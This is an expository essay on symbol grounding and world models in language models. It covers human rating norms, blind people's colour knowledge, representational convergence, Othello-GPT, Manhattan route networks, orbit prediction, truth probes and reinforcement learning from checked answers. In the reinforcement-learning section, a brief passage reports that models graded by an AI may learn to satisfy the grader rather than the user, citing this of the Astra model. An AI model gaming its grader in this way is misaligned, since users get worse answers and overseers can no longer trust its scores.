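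Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on a much wider range of concepts, using two existing collections of human ratings. For one of these, the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on scales such as how pleasant or exciting they are, how big the thing they name is, and how easy it is to picture. Xu and colleagues used seven of these scales, which they called non-sensorimotor because none concerns a particular sense or part of the body.

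For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including awareness of the inside of the body, and through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head. The two collections share 4,442 words.

The researchers put the same questions to four models from 2023. They classed GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as trained on images too. Questions about what "you" experience kept producing the reply that the model had no body, so the researchers asked instead what human beings experience.

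They first compared how each model and the average person ranked the words. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For pleasantness, GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4 scored 0.93. Both scored 0.64 for excitement. Correlations were above 0.50 on most of the seven non-sensorimotor scales but significantly lower for the senses and movement.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with a person as closely as another person would. Then, for each kind of rating, they measured the distance between every pair of words and correlated the model's distances with each person's. Roses and pasta both smell, for example, but a person's ratings across all the senses should put pasta closer to noodles than to roses.

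| | Non-sensorimotor | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with no sign that the model agreed less with people than they did with each other | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |
| Fall in the layout correlation, OpenAI models | (baseline) | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Fall in the layout correlation, Google models | (baseline) | 0.23–0.24 | 0.22 |

All six of the good results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues say the models did worse on the senses than on non-sensorimotor features, and worse still on movement. The results from OpenAI's models fit that description, though the drop for the senses was tiny. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

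Concrete words were not the cause. When the researchers adjusted for how concrete each word was, the pattern hardly changed.

### What the ratings can and cannot show

To rate how much people experience a rose by smelling it, a model needs only the information that roses have a smell. Someone born without a sense of smell could answer correctly, so a high score doesn't show that a model has learned what a rose smells like. The ratings test knowledge about perception, which one would expect text to contain.

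That makes the low scores harder to interpret. Many people have written about kicking balls and chewing toffee, and a model does not need legs or teeth to learn which part of the body does which. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap in movement may exist because writers describe movements less often than sights, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. More text would help with the first problem but not the second, and the study's results are consistent with both explanations.

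The wording of the questions may also matter. GPT-4's ratings of how much people use their hands and arms correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, but for a different set of ratings, about grasping, the correlation was 0.88. GPT-4 had evidently learned a lot about what people can do with their hands, and some of the gap between its ratings and people's may come from odd questions, such as how much one experiences a flower with one's torso.

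The study also offers some evidence on the value of images. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closely related to sight. For example, the correlation for concreteness rose from 0.71 to 0.93. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70 percent of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and about 26 percent between the two Google models.

Training on images may not explain the improvement, because the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have published few details of how they trained them. The GPT-4 in the study may not have learned from images at all. Hauptman and colleagues call the June 2023 version they used text-only, and Chalmers says GPT-4 came in both text-only and multimodal versions.

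In a further test, Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may account for much of what they attribute to vision. They tested only English words, and their four main models are more than three years old, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

### What people born blind know about colour and animals

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who was told that marigolds are yellow might repeat it but think that "yellow" meant how the petals feel.

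Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers also measured how briefly and consistently the sighted people could describe the groups they had made.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description (higher is easier) |
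|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about the colour of animals, even though colour is the easiest feature to put into words. If they had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is.

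The mistakes fit this explanation. Ninety percent of the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, but half said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most blind participants also said that sharks have scales, like other fish, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too small to see easily.

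Colour is much harder to infer from kind, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), therefore separated knowing an object's colour from understanding why it has that colour. Sighted people agreed with one another about the common colours of things more than blind people did, as Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both thought this more likely for strawberries or fire engines than for trousers, and for similar reasons. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black to absorb heat; the fur is white, but the skin under it is black.

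Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people, and GPT-4, how many colours various objects were likely to have. Some of the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and others don't, such as an instruction manual. Sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with that group's. The average correlation between GPT-4's answers and people's was 0.50, whether the people were blind or sighted. One blind participant explained that colours in a children's book grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the manuals began "Most I've seen", which is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it knows something.

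Models and blind people have different strengths. In one study that Hauptman and colleagues cite, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did. Large models get such colours right, probably because they have read far more than anyone has heard. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. GPT-4 describes axolotls as pink, which suggests that a reader with enough text and enough memory can learn these colours from language. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether a model also understands why things have the colours they do or relies on memory.

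People born blind are an imperfect comparison with a text-only model because they have bodies and every other sense. They can learn the shape of a cat by touching one, or the shape of an elephant by touching a toy. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects that can be handled, but relatively less often for animals and for objects that can't be handled. The two groups differed most in their concepts of animals. Similarly, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagree more about how alike two birds or mammals are than about how alike two places are.

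These studies show that language can teach much of what a missing sense would have taught, at least in people who have other senses. They give no direct evidence about a learner that has only language, and Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable. But the studies do count against Locke's view that someone who has never seen colour can learn only isolated facts about it.

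### Do vision models and language models end up alike?

If text mirrors what people see, a network trained on text and one trained on pictures should come to organize things in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images and texts are both partial views of one underlying reality. As models improve, their representations should approach a single ideal representation of that reality, whether they learned from images or text.

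One way to test this is to put a thousand photographs into a vision model and their captions into a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If four of the ten neighbours of a beagle photograph are also neighbours of its caption, the overlap is 40 percent. Two models that placed items at random would overlap by about 1 percent.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that separately trained vision and language models converge, and that what they share reflects fine distinctions in human judgments. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examined how close the match is across 204 pairs of models. Agreement generally rose with the size of the language model, but weakened most when the test required distances to match closely. The models match better on which things are neighbours than on how far apart those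 things are.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on images and text must learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data come from one world and the examples each model learns to treat as related come from the same states of that world. The paper suggests that ordinary language models match vision models only partly because they are not trained this way. Its own text encoder has 109 million weights and was trained on 116 billion tokens of text. It matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did, although they had trained on over 100 times as much text. So the imperfect match is partly due to next-token prediction, and text contains more of the structure it shares with images than ordinary language models extract.

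*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports agreement "approximately up to a rotation". Two maps agree up to a rotation if turning one makes it line up exactly with the other. Each map shows how all the places relate to one another, but not which way is north.

Convergence is good evidence that text carries some of the structure of the visible world, but it doesn't show that a language model has anything like sight. People wrote the captions while looking at the pictures, and sighted people wrote most of the training text, so both already reflected what people had judged by sight to be similar.

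### Do images help with verbal tasks?

Chalmers compared the scores of the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 on standardized tests such as law school exams. The scores were usually the same or very close, and any lead the multimodal version had was small. He suggests that this lead may have come from facts that were in the training images but not in the text. If perception gave a model a much better grasp of the world, one might expect a larger lead, even on purely verbal tests.

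He also argues that if two powerful models of similar design receive the same information, one as images and the other as text, they should do about equally well on verbal tasks. He compares this to the case of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. When she finally sees red, she gains an experience and a new concept. But if she was already a perfect reasoner with all the physical facts, it isn't clear that she can answer any question she couldn't answer before. An ordinary person might well do better after seeing red, as people sometimes do in mathematics when they picture a problem.

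The comparison of the two versions of GPT-4 is from 2023, and a law exam is a poor test of whether sight helps. Trott describes a 2018 experiment on a more suitable task, predicting how similar people find pairs of words. The model had access to a large collection of text and to Google images, and it predicted best when it relied mainly on images for concrete words and on text for abstract ones. So images can help when a verbal question is about how things look, but there is little evidence that they improve a model's verbal reasoning in general.

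### Relations without content

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a language to a codebook that a community shares. A word such as "car" is like an entry number that listeners use to look up what they already know, perhaps a box on four wheels. In their theory, text contains the entry numbers and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine. Text does not contain what the entries stand for in a listener's mind, because that comes from the listener's senses. A text-only model has to infer the content of each entry from its relations to other entries.

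This fits the results on colours, directions and convergence, which all concern relations. Xie and Alanwar also use the theory to explain why people born blind know the colours of animals worst. That is less convincing, because "polar bears are white" is a relation between two entries that text states outright, and large models learn it without vision. A defender of the theory could reply, following Locke, that such facts are harder for a person to remember if they have never seen white, and Kim, Elli and Bedny could not rule this out. But that would explain human memory, and a model's memory may work differently.

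People can also share a language without attaching the same meanings to its words. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably distinct meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin", though each person assumed that others meant the same thing. If a model's concept of a penguin differed from a zookeeper's only as much as a child's does, it would be strange to call that a difference in kind.

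Whether the gap between perception and text is one of kind or of degree depends on what counts as the content of perception. Some of that content is detail, such as how an elephant's grey differs from a pigeon's. Here the gap is one of degree, because writers describe some of the detail and a better model can recover more of it. People also lose detail when they put what they saw into words. In a replication by 22 laboratories, people who described a face 20 minutes after seeing it were 16 percentage points less likely to identify it later than people who had not described it.

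Content may also mean how red looks, which no description seems to supply. If how red looks is part of the ordinary concept of red, a text-only model has at most an incomplete version of that concept. This gap could be called a difference in kind, but it concerns one concept, and a person born blind has the same gap without being a different kind of thinker.

A blind person still knows what "round" and "warm" feel like and can build on that. A defender of a deeper difference can argue that a text-only model has no such starting point for any word, and that having none may be different in kind from having only a few. But the model receives words, numerals and repetitions directly, so "word", "three" and "again" can be about things in its own input, while "red" and "warm" cannot. This supports a difference in the content of many thoughts, especially those about how things look and feel, but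 not the conclusion that the model has no thoughts.

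## Do models trained on sequences represent what the sequences describe?

How much a model can learn about colour or warmth from text matters less if nothing inside it keeps track of what the text describes. Suppose that in a story Ann puts her keys in a drawer and Tom moves them to his coat. Anyone continuing the sentence "Ann needed her keys, but they were" will do better with a record of where the keys are. If a language model has an inner state that records this, it continues word patterns partly by keeping track of a situation, so saying that it only continues word patterns leaves out part of what it does. Such a state would count against the view that a model's states are only ever about words, though it wouldn't prove that the model thinks.

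### Testing for singular and plural

Millière and Buckner use an example from grammar to explain how to test for a representation. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" may do so because it represents the subject as plural, or for some other reason.

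Researchers can start by checking whether the model's activations carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They run the model on many sentences and train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell which it is from the activations alone. If the probe also gets new sentences right, the activations carry that information.

The model may not use that information, though. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the worry with a board game. A model's activations might hold only the list of moves, while the probe learned the rules in its own training and used them to work out the board position from the moves. Researchers therefore also remove the information about number from the activations, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model starts writing "The keys is". Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which erasing this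 information impaired subject-verb agreement.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. If bees occasionally trigger the frog's state for flies, one could say that the state means "fly or bee", in which case it is never mistaken. Calling the response to a bee a mistake requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, such as a teleosemantic one. Given such a theory, researchers can study the model's errors. Suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and changing only that part of the activations to singular makes the model write "is", then the model probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe classifies the subject as singular, the error came from somewhere else.

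Grammatical number is a fact about language, and the harder question is whether models represent anything outside language. Millière and Buckner define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of some domain and affects behaviour. Newman's objection to Russell showed that matching structure alone is easy to find, so the system's success must also depend on the representation. Whether training gives such a state the function of tracking the world is a separate question.

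### A board that no transcript describes

In the game of Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript such as F5 D6 C3 lists only the squares played, not whose disc is on each square or which discs changed colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal games of Othello. The network received no rules and no picture of a board. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each playable square. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one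 of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

They then tried to read the board from the activations using probes. The simplest kind, which takes weighted sums, got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. A slightly more complex kind got as few as 1.7 percent wrong on the trained network, but about 26 percent wrong on an untrained one.

Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc altered. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. None of the training games contained those boards, so Othello-GPT could not have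 learned the right moves for them by linking moves to positions it had seen in training.

The simple probe had failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT instead encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A simple probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly. This makes it much less likely that the probe was working out the board itself, because a probe this simple can compute little on its own. They could also change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left an average of only 0.10 errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*,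 trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

This is strong evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce a representation of something the sequence never describes. But the game is a very small world. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar, in that they allow some moves and forbid others. Some cognitive scientists expect a world model to support planning, but Millière and Buckner report no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to play out future moves.

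### Thousands of small rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT must work out the board another way because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it has only eight layers of calculation and a game can have 60 moves.

The network seems to use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are often right and sometimes conflict. One rule applies when a player has just played A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the inner board towards giving B4, C4 and D4 to that player. When this is wrong, other rules usually correct it in later layers. The rule covers only those squares, so the network needs separate rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Goldstein and Levinstein mention an analysis that puts the number of such rules in the thousands.

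Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal representation of the board becomes fully correct. By then few squares are empty and most of them may be legal, so the network may be finding legal moves without using the full board. But altering the board representation late in the game still changed the network's moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors.

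The heuristics show that Othello-GPT has nothing like the short rule that a human player learns. But the board it puts together from thousands of rules is still a representation, because the interventions show that the model's later steps depend on it.

### A city with impossible streets

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a system has a coherent model. Suppose a player drops discs into a frame with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and the only rule is not to choose a full column. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the frame, will choose legally in more than 99 percent of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They wanted a test that such a program would fail.

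The researchers trained networks on routes between points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of taxi rides, and another from random walks through the streets.

Vafa and colleagues use two measures to test whether a network that generates directions has a coherent map. The first, compression, applies when two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes. The same continuations are now possible for both, so the network should allow the same ones. The second, distinction, applies when the taxis are at different corners. Some continuation will then be possible for one taxi but not the other, and the network should be able to identify it.

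| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression: same corner, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction: share of real differences detected | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours | 0% | 74% |

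The shortest-route network found the true shortest path between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time. It could do this without a coherent map if it had learned which turns usually lead from one part of town to another. It would then only need to treat two routes as meeting at the same corner when a detour took it off the usual path, and it failed when it had to take detours.

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

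Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) came to a different conclusion about the same random-walk network. Its analysis of the activations found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan, and interventions showed that the network uses this map to navigate. The strange streets were therefore poor evidence of what the network represented. The paper treats learning a city's layout and navigating it reliably as separate abilities, so a network can have a good map and still give bad directions. The shortest-route network showed the opposite pattern, giving good directions but doing badly on every test of its map.

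What a network learns also depends on how it is trained. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models to move around grids. The one that learned from random walks developed a map-like system of coordinates, and by its middle layers it no longer relied on its earlier moves. Training on optimal paths produced a strategy that depended on the path taken so far, and this strategy remained even after further training on random walks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a different training objective gave a more consistent map of Manhattan from the same random walks.

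Vafa and colleagues saw the same effect of training data in Othello. The network trained on random games, which is the one with thousands of heuristics, did well on both compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did badly. A messy method can evidently produce fairly coherent results. It is hard to say which kind of data web text resembles, because people write with a purpose, as taxi drivers drive with one, but also approach the same facts from many directions.

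The study's only test of ordinary language models used puzzles about who sits where in a row of three. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But it scored only 21 percent on compression, which tests whether a model treats two sets of clues as equivalent when they leave the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is old by now, but the gap between its scores is a good reason not to infer a coherent world model from correct answers.

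### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues tested what a network infers from a little new information. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine the future of an orbit, so a network that relies on these quantities should easily learn a new task that depends on them. The researchers gave the network small amounts of further training on such tasks. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

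One task was to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, with *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two masses and *r* for the distance between them,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network further on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's, although the same search found the right law for a predictor given the true masses and positions.

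Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The network began training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it only partly learned this from examples. The best simple reading of its tokens accounted for 86 percent of the variation in true position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. Because the network couldn't measure distances well, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

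When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, a similar network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. Over short intervals, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one but too few to trace an ellipse.

So the 2025 result shows that a model can make excellent predictions after learning very little physics. It doesn't show that predicting sequences can never lead a model to physics, and Liu and colleagues got a better result by making choices suited to the problem. A network that fits ellipses has also learned something true about orbits. Kepler's ellipses gave nearly perfect predictions decades before Newton explained them, and Kepler was still thinking about planets without that explanation.

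In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, training networks further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. The networks had recovered what Vafa and colleagues call "enough of" the board. This is expected when training rewards only next-token prediction, because learning a distinction that never affects what comes next doesn't lower the loss. In a long text, though, most facts about the situation affect some later word. It matters where Ann's keys are when she reaches the door, even if the next ten sentences are about the weather.

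### Places, plans and truth in language models

Early studies of ordinary language models mostly looked for internal maps. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who probed the Llama-2 models for places and dates. They could project the activations for names of cities and landmarks onto something close to a real map, and events lined up roughly in chronological order. This shows that the models contain the information, but showing that they use it requires an intervention.

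In their study of directions, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1, along with a few examples that said where the 1 was. After seeing examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could also name south and west. It adapted when they rotated the whole grid, so it wasn't just recalling that "north" means up. Once the examples had fixed one direction, GPT-3 could get the others from the relations among the words.

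Goldstein and Levinstein put more weight on a 2024 experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues. Someone in a windowless office who never sees the weather can still estimate the chance of rain, and update that estimate each day, by noting whether a colleague arrives with an umbrella. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by hidden states, like the weather in this example. The networks' activations formed a pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would give to each hidden state, even when that pattern was a fractal. The activations also carried information about tokens beyond the next one.

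A model has to keep track of which property belongs to which entity in a text. If Ann has a red coat and Tom has a blue one, it has to link red to Ann's coat and blue to Tom's. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 study that found that language models added a matching tag to the activations for a thing and its property. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion weights can track entities through naturalistic stories better than people can.

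There is also evidence that models plan. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researchers found that when the model writes rhyming verse, features for a rhyming word become active before it starts the line ending with that word. The model still produces one token at a time, but the earlier tokens in the line depend partly on a word it has not yet produced. The researchers also found that many of the same features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, which would be surprising if the features represented only English words.

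Researchers have had more trouble finding a representation of truth in models. If a model has beliefs, one might expect it to represent some sentences as true and others as false, and several researchers have trained probes to detect this. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular versions of these probes, those that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

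A probe could do worse than guessing on negated sentences if it has really learned to detect whether a sentence sounds like something from an encyclopedia, and it ignores "not". It would correctly accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is in Spain". But it would also accept "Paris is not in France" and reject "Paris is not in Spain", so it would get every negation wrong.

The failure shows that these probes had not found a general representation of truth. The models might still have one, since a probe can miss a representation that exists, as the first simple probes for Othello did. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, consistent with the model's other such states, readable in the same way across topics, and used to produce answers. They hold that existing methods have not yet found a state that meets all these conditions.

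A model's confidence is also hard to measure. The model may give a different figure each time it is asked, and the probability it assigns to a token is not the same as its confidence in a claim. After "What is the capital of France?", a model could give "Paris" a probability of only 0.6 because it could also begin its answer with "The capital".

### From representations to beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models have robust representations, but they find the evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive because these also require stable dispositions to act. A person who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen tends to go there, however someone words the question. Small changes to a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires.

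They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the varied behaviour might come from a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second reply risks explaining too much, since almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please someone.

Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails, and we naturally describe this in terms of what they want and believe. Goldstein and Levinstein point out, however, that a user sets the goal and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. These are reasons to doubt that an agent has lasting desires of its own, but they are weaker evidence against beliefs, because a person following someone else's instructions still needs beliefs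 about how to carry them out.

### How coherent is human knowledge?

Many people would fail the compression test in their own town. Someone who drives to work the same way every day may get lost after one road closure, and may not recognize a familiar junction when coming from the other side. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, although it is to the west. People seem to reason that Nevada is east of California, a heuristic that usually works, like the rule about A4.

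It is fairer to compare representations by how widely they work and how badly they fail in unfamiliar cases than by whether they are fully coherent. If knowledge had to be fully coherent, most of what people know about geography would not count, and Othello-GPT would come closer to the standard than most drivers. The shortest-route network did much worse than an ordinary driver would, since random detours at one turn in ten ruined 92 percent of its routes.

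People can also find and repair their own inconsistencies. Someone who looks up Reno on a map will see the mistake and can work out what led to it. The Manhattan networks could not do this, because they could only produce the next turn. A present-day assistant can at least write out what it has said about two streets and compare the statements, so it may not differ from people in this way.

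## What changes when models also learn from checked answers, images and action?

The Othello and Manhattan networks, like GPT-2, learned only by predicting sequences. The leading systems of late 2026 have also learned in other ways. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September, credits work on pretraining, alignment and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Astra can also look at pictures and operate a computer. The description "a system that generates word sequences from web text" covers only how its training began.

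### How a model learns from marked attempts

Suppose a developer wants a pretrained model to get better at multiplication and gives it 27 × 43. The model writes eight answers, drawing one token at a time as usual. The answers differ because the draws are random. A program gives each answer 1 point if its final number is 1,161 and 0 if it isn't.

If two of the eight are right, the average score is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves 0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. With *R* for an attempt's score and R̄ for the average, the method then changes the weights as follows:

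change in weights ∝ (R − R̄) × gradient of log p(attempt)

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that makes the model's attempt more likely. Pretraining changes the weights in the same way, but always to make text that somebody wrote more likely. When a model learns from checked answers, it writes the text itself, and the score determines whether that text becomes more or less likely.

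Pretraining favours the methods people write most often, but training on checked answers can make a rare method common if it works more often. Suppose a model answers multiplication problems immediately in 90 percent of its attempts, because people on the web seldom show their working, and is right in 10 percent of those. In its other attempts it multiplies digit by digit and is right 90 percent of the time. The average score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. On average, digit-by-digit attempts score 0.72 above that and immediate answers score 0.08 below it, so over many rounds of training the model will come to write out its working.

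Learning from checked answers still depends heavily on pretraining. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. A network with random weights, choosing among 50,000 tokens, would produce a particular four-token answer about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Pretraining makes the model good enough to succeed sometimes, and supplies most of the facts and methods it tries. Games are easier in this respect, because somebody wins even when both players move at random. Ma and Narayanan cite programs that learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any human. They also cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which language models improved by generating their own training data and keeping what passed a check.

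Checked answers supply two things that text alone does not. First, the score depends on whether the answer is correct. Pretraining loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true, but a program that checks multiplication scores a right answer above a wrong one, even if the wrong one is more familiar. Second, the score depends on what the model did, just as what a baby sees next depends on whether it pushed a cup.

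But a program can only enforce what it can check. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues that developers can produce endless mathematics and coding problems with answers they know to be correct, whereas nobody can verify a military strategy in the same way. When another AI system grades the answers, a model may learn to satisfy the grader. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the November version of Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

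### Can training give a state the function of tracking the world?

Harnad asked how symbols come to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same about the lists of numbers inside a neural network. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
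| Sensorimotor | The system's own images, sounds and movements to do with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs, while the other four kinds connect one representation to another. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding as the remedy, but Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it is not enough. If "dog" gets its meaning from an inner picture, something still has to make that picture about dogs.

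Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement the person makes from birth. Developers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would learn from abundant sights, sounds and movements, and it would probably talk more convincingly than a language model. But like a language model, it would have learned by predicting records of other people's dealings with the world. They conclude that the two differ in degree, because their data contain different amounts of information about the world.

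According to the theories they favour, as well as the one about the frog and its flies, a state is about dogs only if selection or learning has given it the function of carrying information about dogs.

According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin questioned in 2021 whether next-token prediction could give a state that sort of function. A state that helps predict "boiled" may carry information about kettles and still have only the function of tracking words.

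One answer is that a thing can have a function that serves a further end. Evolution kept hearts because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping blood is their function. Training might likewise keep a state because tracking kettles lowers the loss, and tracking kettles would then be the state's function. This has to be shown case by case, as experiments on Othello-GPT did for states that track discs on a board.

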